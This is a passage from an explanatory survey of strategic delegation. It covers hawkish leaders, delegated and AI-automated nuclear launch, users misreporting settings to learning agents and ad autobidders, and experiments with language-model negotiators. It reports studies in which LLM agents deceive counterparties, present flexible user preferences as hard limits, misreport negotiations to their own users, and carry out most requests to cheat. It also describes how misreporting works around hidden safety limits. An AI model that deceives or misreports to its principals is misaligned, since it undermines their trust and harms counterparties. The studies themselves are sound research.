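Hawkish leaders are more dangerous when the stakes are uncertain. If the winner took 60 instead of 40, a leader with a bias of 2 would already demand 10, and one with a bias of 3 would demand about 17. A faithful leader on the other side would refuse the larger demand, and the countries would fight.

Suppose the first country must choose its leader before it knows whether the spoils will be 40 or 60, and the second country then chooses its own. A leader with a bias of 2 always avoids war, and gains the first country 5 if the spoils are 40 and 10 if they are 60. A leader with a bias of 3 gains it 10 if the spoils are 40 but causes a war if they are 60. The more hawkish leader is better if the chance that the spoils are 40 is above 80%. If that chance is 90%, the first country gains 8 on average from a bias of 3 and 5.5 from a bias of 2, so its citizens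 do best to accept a 10% risk of war.

In this model, citizens gain from a hawk only through payments between countries. A hawk cannot deter an invasion the way one can in the province example, because an attacked country always fights. If countries cannot pay each other, citizens therefore want a faithful leader, who will start a war only when they would. Jackson and Morelli point out that payments and enforceable treaties, which help countries settle disputes, may indirectly cause wars by giving citizens a reason to choose hawks.

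Payments are also less reliable when nothing enforces the peace, because the territory or money makes the recipient stronger and it may attack anyway. In one example, the winner takes 10% of the loser's wealth and the aggressor's leader has a bias of 4. A payment of 10 raises the chance that the aggressor wins from a half to three quarters, so the aggressor still attacks. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace.

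Two faithful leaders never fight if their countries can make payments and keep their promises, since war wastes wealth that they could divide. Jackson and Morelli suggest this explains why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming democratic leaders are less biased. But in the same model, voters have a reason to elect a biased leader. Strategic voters might still avoid war, but one country would usually pay the other.

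*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In this version, a country that can choose its leader always picks one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay.

### Hawks who make peace

The old saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that a leader known for hostility to an enemy can make peace with it without looking naive. If so, citizens who choose a hawk don't necessarily give up chances to end a conflict.

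Suppose voters think a rival is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about peace. A dovish leader, who knows more than the voters, offers talks to every sincere rival and 80% of insincere ones. A hawk offers talks to half of the sincere rivals and 5% of the insincere ones. Voters should then put the chance that the rival is sincere at about 56% if the dove proposes talks and about 91% if the hawk does.

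If voters support talks only when they are at least two thirds sure that the rival is sincere, the hawk can make peace with half of the sincere rivals and the dove with none. If voters would support talks by either leader, the dove makes peace with twice as many sincere rivals as the hawk. The hawk's advantage therefore depends on how sceptical voters are, and a hawk who almost never wants talks will rarely use it.

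Earlier evidence was mixed on whether hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this in a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and found that they are.

Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may face disadvantages abroad that could offset their advantage at home. This would limit the value of choosing a hawk, because the reputation that makes a leader's threats believable can also make peace offers look like a trick.

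### Leaving retaliation to someone else

Even a very hawkish leader may not be willing to start a nuclear war. If both sides could still strike back after being hit, launching a weapon would invite the destruction of the leader's own country. A threat to start a nuclear war is especially doubtful when a country makes it on behalf of an ally. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

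Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, which makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in. A state can create a similar risk by giving commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that this hands the decision to people who may be less likely to be deterred by the prospect of mutual destruction.

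A small risk of nuclear war can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose each of two nuclear powers could seize territory worth 10 from the other, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the victim's leaders decide whether to launch, they will not do so over a loss of 10. But if there is a 2% chance that a local commander will launch, the attacker expects to lose about 20 from the war and gain less than 10 from the territory, so it does not attack.

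The commander might also launch by mistake. If the chance of this is 0.5%, each country loses 5 on average. The table shows each side's expected payoff with this risk included, assuming that a side that delegates is safe from attack and a side that doesn't delegate loses its territory.

| | Second side keeps control | Second side delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First side keeps control | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
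| First side delegates | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. The territory only changes hands, while a mistaken launch destroys wealth on both sides.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could find no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

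Dead Hand fits the theory only partly. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders, who would presumably have wanted to retaliate anyway. The problem was more one of ability than of willingness, so an agent that shared the leaders' goals could have solved it. A person also still had to launch the weapons.

Human judgement can stop a false alarm from escalating. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it to his superiors, who might have ordered retaliation. A machine programmed to pass on every warning would have reported it. Another Soviet program, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike, but the Soviets gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. The resulting bias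 contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise later that year.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

Delegating a launch to a fully automatic system would go further than delegating it to an officer. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer takes no account of whether a launch would be irrational unless somebody programs it to. A leader who switches on such a system may therefore be able to make a threat that nobody would believe from a person. They compare switching on the system to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

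*Delegating Destruction* (2026) reports three experiments that tested the argument with British participants. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO's response. Members of the public each read one of the two versions, and members of parliament read both in random order.

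The table shows the effect of the automatic threat compared with the ordinary one.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
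| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker effect on support for defying Russia. The politicians were less willing to defy the automatic threat, although they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates or thought it easier to justify backing down.

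Even when the threat was automated, between 42% and 47% of participants in the first experiment supported defying it. Making the threat explicit also had a sizeable effect. When Putin warned NATO without mentioning nuclear weapons, 35% of the same participants thought he would probably use one, compared with 56% after an explicit threat.

Participants in the experiments learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its opponents of this, which is the main practical obstacle. It could perhaps run a test or make public statements, but opponents might suspect that the leader could still switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim could frighten an opponent, but they did not test this.

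*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) warns that a country could use a system like Dead Hand, the Soviet semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system, offensively, to stop others from helping a country it invades. It also notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American Dead Hand to deter nuclear attacks.

### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Schwartz and Horowitz report that Russia has not. Lawfare describes an understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. As far as is known, Donald Trump has not rescinded it. A US-led political declaration on military AI recommends human involvement in all nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes the declaration's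 guidelines as voluntary.

In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The same week, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

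On 4 December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it easy to disavow launches by algorithm but have not formally renounced them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that there are also no agreed definitions or ways to hold states to account. An officer who approves whatever a computer recommends could count as human control, as could a commander with standing orders to retaliate.

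A state would find it hard to break such a promise secretly and still use automation to coerce others, because its opponents would have to know or suspect that the system existed. A state that wanted only to be sure of retaliating would not need to reveal the system.

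## Misreporting to learning agents and automated bidders

An owner who wants an aggressive manager has to find one or write a contract that produces one, while someone who uses a software agent may only have to enter a different number. Many agents ask their users for a few settings, such as what an item is worth to them, and then learn from experience how to act. Kolumbus and Nisan, whose quantity example had firms understating their costs, study when users of such agents gain by entering false numbers.

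The agents learn by minimizing regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, given the moves the other side actually made. If an agent earned 50 over 100 rounds and would have earned 70 by always playing its best single action, its regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. A regret-minimizing agent brings its average regret per round towards zero as the rounds go on. One common method, multiplicative weights, plays an action more often when it would have done well in past rounds.

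Regret holds the other side's moves fixed, so the agent ignores the possibility that playing differently would have changed them. Its user can take that possibility into account.

In the users' game, each person chooses what to tell their own agent. Each user enters her settings once, the agents play many rounds, and she receives the average payoff according to her true preferences. Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' game manipulation-free if honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user gains by lying when everyone else is honest. They study games where the long-run averages are the same whichever regret-minimizing algorithms the agents use, because in other games the result can depend on how the agents learn.

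### Hiding a dominant action

A dominant action is best for a player whatever the other side does. A player who has one can still gain by misleading her agent about it. In the game below, which is like one of Kolumbus and Nisan's, the first user's agent chooses Top or Bottom and the second user's agent chooses Left or Right. The table lists the first user's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
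| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is always better for the first user (2 instead of 1, or 4 instead of 3). If both users are honest, the first agent learns to play Bottom, the second learns to reply with Left, and each user gets 2.

Now suppose the first user tells her agent that Top against Left is worth 5 instead of 1. Her agent no longer has a dominant action. On average, it plays Top half the time, and the second agent plays Left only a quarter of the time. By their true preferences, the first user gets 3 and the second gets 2.5.

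The second user can then gain by telling his agent that Left against Top is worth almost 4 instead of 3. If the first user exaggerates even more, the agents end up playing Top and Right almost all the time, which gives the users payoffs of about 3 and 4. Neither user can gain more than a tiny amount by changing their report, and both do better than if they had been honest.

The first user gains because the other agent learns to play Right when the first user's agent often plays Top. Suppose a player has a dominant action but would do better by committing to another action and letting the other side reply. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the users' game is then not manipulation-free, as long as she can misreport enough of her preferences. This fits a more general result in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), that any regret-minimizing algorithm converges to a best reply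 if the other side plays the same strategy in every round.

A false setting can therefore work as a commitment even if the other side never sees it, because the other agent responds to the play it causes. The user still has to keep the false setting, because if she switches back to the true one, her agent will return to Bottom and the other agent will eventually return to Left.

### Matching pennies

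In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so neither can settle on one action. Kolumbus and Nisan use this version:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

With honest reports, the first agent plays Top two thirds of the time on average, and the second plays Left two fifths of the time. If the second agent plays Left more often than that, the first shifts towards Top, which drives the second back towards Right.

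The first user wants the second agent to play Left more often, and she can achieve this by telling her own agent that Top against Left is worth 1 instead of 2. Her agent then shifts towards Top only when the second agent plays Left more than half the time. The second user can gain in a similar way by understating his payoff of 3. The table shows the average payoffs.

| Reports | First user | Second user |
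|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Only the first lies, reporting 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Only the second lies, reporting 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both report 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equilibrium: the first reports 3, the second 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Both users do better when they both report 1 than when they are both honest, but each could then gain by changing their report. In equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this holds for every two-action game of this type. They also prove that such a game is manipulation-free only if its equilibrium stays the same when the players are swapped, as in ordinary matching pennies, where both sides play each action half the time.

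### Auctions between learning agents

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person who bids for herself does best to bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so she should bid less than the item is worth.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that people who report their values to learning agents have a reason to lie in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones.

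Suppose two agents bid in a long series of second-price auctions, and their users have reported values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins nearly every time. The second agent then earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to settle on 0.5, and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5. These bids set the price, which averages about 0.27 in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation.

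Now suppose the first user's true value is only 0.4. Her agent almost always loses if she reports this honestly, but if she reports 1, it almost always wins and she gains about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the user who values it less, and the seller gets about half of what the second user would have paid.

In a first-price auction, an agent that bids far above its rival overpays whenever it wins, so it learns to bid only slightly more than the rival does. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the agents rarely choose actions that have clearly done worse in the past, and their average play converges, the user who reports the higher value wins and pays roughly the lower reported value. The users are then effectively in a second-price auction where the agents bid the reported values, so neither user gains by misreporting their value.

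But this does not extend to first-price auctions that sell two advertising slots at once. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one, and a click is worth 1 to each of two users. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value allowed and the other reports about 0.54. The seller then gets 11% of the slots' value, compared with the 31% it would get if both users were honest. This is another game of chicken, because each user would rather be the one who reports the high value, but both lose money if both do.

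*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) extends the users' game by letting users have their agents pay other agents for taking particular actions.

### Advertisers and their bidding software

Online advertisers already use such agents on a large scale. According to *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023), all the major advertising platforms offer automated bidding. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru et al., 2024) describes the main products. An advertiser can enter a daily budget and let the software get as many clicks as possible. She can also set a target for the average cost of each sale or sign-up, or for the return on her spending. The software then decides how much to bid each time a search or page visit creates a chance to show an ad.

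An advertiser can have a reason to understate its budget, because the report can change the prices. At any given prices, a smaller budget buys less. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with two advertisers, whose budgets are 20 and 49, and four ad slots sold in separate second-price auctions.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
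|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to the second advertiser | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each agent sets its bids by multiplying its advertiser's values by a single number, and tries to win as much value as its budget allows. For each report by the first advertiser, the table shows an equilibrium that the agents can reach.

| First advertiser reports | First agent's multiplier | Second agent's multiplier | First advertiser wins | She pays | Value to her |
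|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (honest) | 0.70 | 0.91 | Slots 1 and 2 | 19.1 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 | Slots 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 72.1 |

In the second row, the first agent bids 30 for slot 3 and 20 for slot 4. Winning both would cost the second agent 50, more than its budget, so it takes only slot 4. It bids low on the other three slots, so they are cheap for the first advertiser.

If the first advertiser were honest, the agents could reach either outcome. If she reports 10, the first outcome is impossible because she would have to pay 19.1. Alimohammadi and colleagues say that only the second outcome remains, so the false report protects her from the worse one.

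They also find that advertisers can gain by lying in first-price auctions, unless the agents must use a single multiplier for all their bids. Using a single multiplier is not optimal in a first-price auction, and advertisers might avoid this restriction by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. In both kinds of auction, the incentive to lie is weaker when advertisers compete closely for all the same slots.

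Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that the earlier paper's test of honesty is too strict, because an auction passes only if the worst outcome after an honest report is at least as good as the best outcome after any lie. They instead compare worst outcomes with worst outcomes and best with best. By either comparison, advertisers with cost targets gain nothing by understating them in second-price auctions. The proof covers any number of advertisers if agents can bid separately for each slot, but only two if agents use a single multiplier. The proof does not cover budgets, so it does not rule out the example above.

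Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, show that an advertiser who sets a higher return target in a second-price market can earn more revenue, because the new target changes how the other agents bid. They find that first-price auctions generally avoid this and other problems.

An advertiser may also gain by understating her budget when her agent's goal differs from her own. Feng and colleagues describe two agents competing for the same ads in first-price auctions. If the advertisers set only budgets, the agents spend them in full and split the ads in proportion to the budgets.

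Suppose the rival's budget is 1, and all the ads together are worth 16 to the advertiser. If she enters a budget of 15, she wins 15/16 of the ads, worth 15, and gains nothing. If she enters 3, she wins 3/4 of the ads, worth 12, and gains 9. Her agent would spend any budget she gave it, because it tries to win ads and doesn't count the money as a cost.

When advertisers choose their budgets strategically in this way, the market can still work fairly well. Feng and colleagues measure the outcome by what advertisers would be willing to pay for the ads they get, and prove that any equilibrium in which advertisers don't randomize achieves at least half of the maximum. But if advertisers can set a maximum bid but not a budget, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

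### False reports that correct an agent

In the last example, the advertiser gains from a smaller budget even though her rival's budget stays the same. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) isolates this kind of gain by treating the agent as a fixed rule that turns each report into an action and holding the other side's behaviour fixed.

The user can steer her agent only to the actions that some report would produce. Dube shows that the most she can gain by lying is her payoff from the best of these actions minus her payoff from the action that follows an honest report. He calls this difference the agent's within-range regret. Honesty is therefore best exactly when this regret is zero. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives a single quantity to measure for any agent.

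Suppose an agent always bids the value its user reports. The item is worth 200 to the user, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300.

| Report and bid | Chance of winning | Average gain, first-price | Average gain, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 200 (honest) | 2/3 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 300 | 1 | −100 | 50.0 |

In the first-price auction, the agent bids too much if the user reports her value honestly, and she does best to report 100. In the second-price auction, she does best to report honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite, so the best report depends on the agent as well as the auction. Their agents learn to bid less than the reported value in first-price auctions, and Dube's agent does not.

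In Dube's example, the user gains from lying because the agent was not acting in her interest, and the false report brings its behaviour closer to what she wants. The rival never responds, so this motive differs from commitment, which benefits the user only through the rival's response.

A false report of this kind also avoids the difficulties of commitment, because the rival doesn't have to learn about it and the user has no reason to undo it later. But it doesn't help the user if the agent is already faithful, whereas commitment can help even then. An advertiser who misstates her target may have both motives, because a new target can correct her own agent and change the bids of others.

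### Limits on what an agent may do

Companies often put limits on agents, such as a maximum bid or a rule against certain requests. Suppose an agent in the first-price auction would normally make the best bid, which is half the reported value, but a cautious designer limits bids to 40% of that value. If the item is worth 200 to a user, her agent bids 80 instead of 100 when she reports honestly. She can restore the bid of 100 by reporting 250.

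Dube proves that no limit can have all three of these properties when the user has a single best action:

- The limit is binding, meaning that an honest report does not lead to the user's best action.
- The limit preserves honesty, meaning that the user cannot gain by lying.
- The limit preserves capability, meaning that some report still leads to her best action.

A user gains by misreporting if an honest report does not lead to the best action but another report does. A binding limit therefore keeps users honest only if no report can lead to the best action. A fixed maximum bid of 40 meets this condition when the best bid is higher, because the user's report cannot raise the limit.

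The user's incentive to misreport also depends on where the designer puts the limit. If the agent chooses the best action from those the limit allows, the user has no reason to lie, although the limit may rule out the action she most prefers. If the agent chooses freely and a filter then changes the result, she may be able to get around the filter by misreporting. Dube suggests this is why people rephrase their requests to get past a language model's safety training.

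Capability here means what is best for the user, which may be bad for others. A rule against helping to build a weapon is meant to prevent some actions, so a designer would not consider the lost capability a drawback.

Dube tested the argument in July 2026 on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. Dube instructed each model to maximize the client's expected gain, then reduced the part of any bid above 40 by 60% without telling the model.

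For example, if the client's value is 200, a model that bids the ideal 100 ends up with a bid of 64, and the client gains 29.0 on average. If the client instead claims a value of 380, the model bids 190, the limit reduces that bid to 100, and the client gains 33.3.

With every model, clients did better by overstating their values than by reporting them honestly. Averaged over client values from 100 to 300, the gain from misreporting was between 2.2 and 5.8, depending on the model, and the best reports were about 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value. The largest gain is about 15% of what a client could earn with ideal bidding. The models with smaller gains mostly bid less accurately.

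Dube also tried other ways of limiting the bids. With a fixed maximum of 40, clients gained nothing by lying to any model, but they lost 16.2 on average compared with ideal bidding. He then let five of the models choose from a short list of allowed bids. Four picked the best bid after an honest report, while GPT-4o bid too much. When he told the same five models the formula for the limit, two adjusted their bids almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, which increased the gain from lying.

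The test shows that current models bid well enough for a hidden limit to reward lying, but most of the result follows mathematically from the limit. Dube chose the limit himself, so the test does not show that real safety training has the same effect. A computer program tried out the reports, so the test also does not show that people would find the best lie. Dube leaves open whether all users exaggerating at once would be an equilibrium. In his auction the rival's bids never change, but in a real market the rival may be another user's agent, and that user may also be exaggerating.

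## Language-model agents told to be tough, patient or soft

Users of bidding software steer their agents by entering numbers. A language model also takes instructions in ordinary words, so its user can ask for a negotiator that is friendly, stubborn or in no hurry. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Phelps and Russell (2025) gave models cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles, which changed how much the models gave away and how often they cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

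Whether such a change pays depends on how the other side reacts.

### Patience as a setting

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with one another 9,840 times. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The prompts gave the payoff formulas and each side's patience, measured as in Rubinstein's model.

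Patience explained 90% of the variation that the design produced in how the gain was split. When the three companies' best models played each other, buyers with a patience of 0.9 got 81% of the gain against sellers with a patience of 0.4. With the numbers swapped, buyers got 46%. Theory predicts 91% and 13%, so the splits shifted in the predicted direction but stayed closer to even.

A principal can prompt her agent with a level of patience that differs from her own. For example, a firm that loses 30% of a deal's value by waiting a round can tell its agent that it loses only 10%. To test whether this benefits the principal, Liang and Xu set the patience of one side's agent to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, kept the other side's at 0.9, and calculated the principal's payoff from her true patience. The table covers 36 combinations of model, buyer type and who proposes first.

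| Principal's true patience | Side | Combinations where the true value was the best setting | Best setting on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 of 36 | True value for 4 models, lower for 5 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 of 36 | True value for all 9 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 of 36 | True value for 4 models, higher for 3, lower for 2 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 of 36 | Higher for 7 models, true value for 2 |

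The results for sellers roughly matched Rubinstein's formula. Sellers with a true patience of 0.7 usually gained by overstating it, and those at 0.9 had no higher setting to choose. The results for buyers did not match the formula, and with five of the nine models, a patient buyer did better when the prompt understated her patience.

Delay may be part of the reason. These models took about three rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25, and the delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gain. An agent told to be patient may haggle for longer at its principal's expense.

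For principals with a patience of 0.9, the best setting beat the true one by an average of 75 units of payoff for buyers and 18 for sellers, in a market where contracts run to a few hundred units. Some of this gain is luck, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, and each combination had only 15 negotiations per setting. But their statistical tests show that payoffs differed between settings by more than chance would explain.

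Liang and Xu vary only one side's setting at a time, however, so the other side's setting never changes in response. They leave for later work the game in which both principals choose their settings. They also make both numbers common knowledge, whereas in a real negotiation the other side would see only the offers.

A firm can also get a tougher negotiator by switching vendors. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 70% of the gain with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's models. Against the other companies' best models, Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen got 27% as a seller. Gemini's first offers claimed between 82% and 92% of the gain. A rival may find it easier to learn which vendor a firm uses than what the firm's prompt says.

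### Warm, dominant and aggressive negotiators

Most people are more likely to tell their agent to be nice or to drive a hard bargain than to set its patience to 0.9. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

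In the first version, warm agents closed more deals, so they earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues. But when a negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less of the value and dominant agents claimed more. Cai and Cont's seller faced a similar tradeoff, since a higher price floor brought her better terms but fewer sales.

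Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign the prompts at random, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully their writers prepared. The results are also averaged across all opponents, so they don't show which stance works best against a particular one. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, list this as an open question and note that interpersonal theory predicts that dominance invites submission. If that held between agents, toughness would make the opponent back down, as aggressive output does in quantity competition. If dominance instead provoked dominance, two principals who both chose it would often fail to reach a deal.

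In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or at what price, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Employees told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic put the answers into each agent's prompt, and the agents then traded real belongings with one another. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that some people asked for a friendly approach and others for tactics like "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

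A better model did help. Sellers whose agents ran on Opus, the stronger of the two models Anthropic used, got $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

The blogger dgallitelli adds that about 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who did so seemed to get $6.04 more per item, a difference just short of statistical significance, but they had also set asking prices $26 higher. The advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for asking price, so the sellers' prices seem to have mattered more than their tone.

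### How the other agent reacts

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also found that numbers had a large effect on negotiations. Its agents negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued.

In some runs, Cosentino and colleagues gave one agent a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The informed agents identified those priorities correctly and early but did not reliably benefit from knowing them. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one, because the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3 and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025,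 so newer models may bargain better.

In Schelling's account of strategic delegation, a rival gives way to a stubborn agent because that is its best reply, so it is odd that these sellers gave way when they could have held out for something. A buyer might therefore gain by announcing false priorities to sellers like these, but the lists in the experiment were true, so this has not been tested here.

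*LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models responded less to their circumstances. People adapted to their opponents, while the models made opening offers at the extremes of the possible range regardless of their bargaining power. Looking tough would not make such an agent back down. Liang and Xu's agents did respond to the other side's patience, but their prompts stated that patience as a number.

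### Agents that harden their users' limits

Agents sometimes become tougher without anyone asking them to. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one version, an agent had its user's preferences in its prompt and bargained alone. In the other, it had to ask the user, played by another model, for those preferences and get the user's consent to any deal.

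Agents presented a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed requirement in 17.35% of runs with a user present and 2.92% of runs without one. In one case, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". The agent used a false limit like the ones Schelling recommends, but its principal had not chosen it.

Hardening a preference also brought little benefit, as its correlation with the payoff was only 0.08. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but most of this gain seems to come from what the user told them. The gain vanished when the user answered every question with a line like "I'll leave it to you", and it fell to 7.0% when the user gave information only at the start. Agents with a user also made smaller concessions in six of the seven games, and smaller concessions were associated with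 slightly higher payoffs.

False limits may have achieved so little because the other agent could not check whether a limit was real. As with price floors, claiming false limits also makes real ones harder to believe.

Users cannot fully trust these agents either. In about 13% of runs with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation to them. For example, one agent pushed its user to accept a deal by saying the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so.

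Telling agents to be tough can make them less honest. In the strategy game from *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), agents told to negotiate aggressively deceived others significantly more often than agents without that instruction. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that bargaining for the highest payoff was associated with deception, both in several companies' models and in agents trained specifically to bargain. The agents used bland language while making offers past the other side's walk-away point.

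### When delegation makes cheating easier

A principal may also choose a ruthless setting because it spares her from saying what she wants. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten private die rolls, with more pay for higher numbers. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others passed the task to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

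| How people instructed the machine | Honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote down what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without telling the machine to lie. The experimenters paid whatever the machine reported, so people had no rival to influence, and their use of the dial was not strategic delegation.

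Whether people want others to see their instructions helps to tell the two motives apart. An owner who gives her salesman a price floor wants buyers to know about it. Someone who sets the dial to "maximize profit" would usually prefer that nobody saw it, because, as Köbis and colleagues point out, people stay honest partly to avoid being seen as dishonest. If people choose tougher settings when the settings are secret, they are probably not trying to make a commitment.

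In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They asked machines to cheat no more than they asked humans to. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they earned money for complying. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions reduced the models' cheating the most, but usually did not eliminate it.

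A principal who wants an agent to bluff about its limits may therefore find a machine easier to use than a person. That would make it easier to try distorting an agent's objectives, whether or not doing so influences the other side.

### Pricing agents and a few changed words

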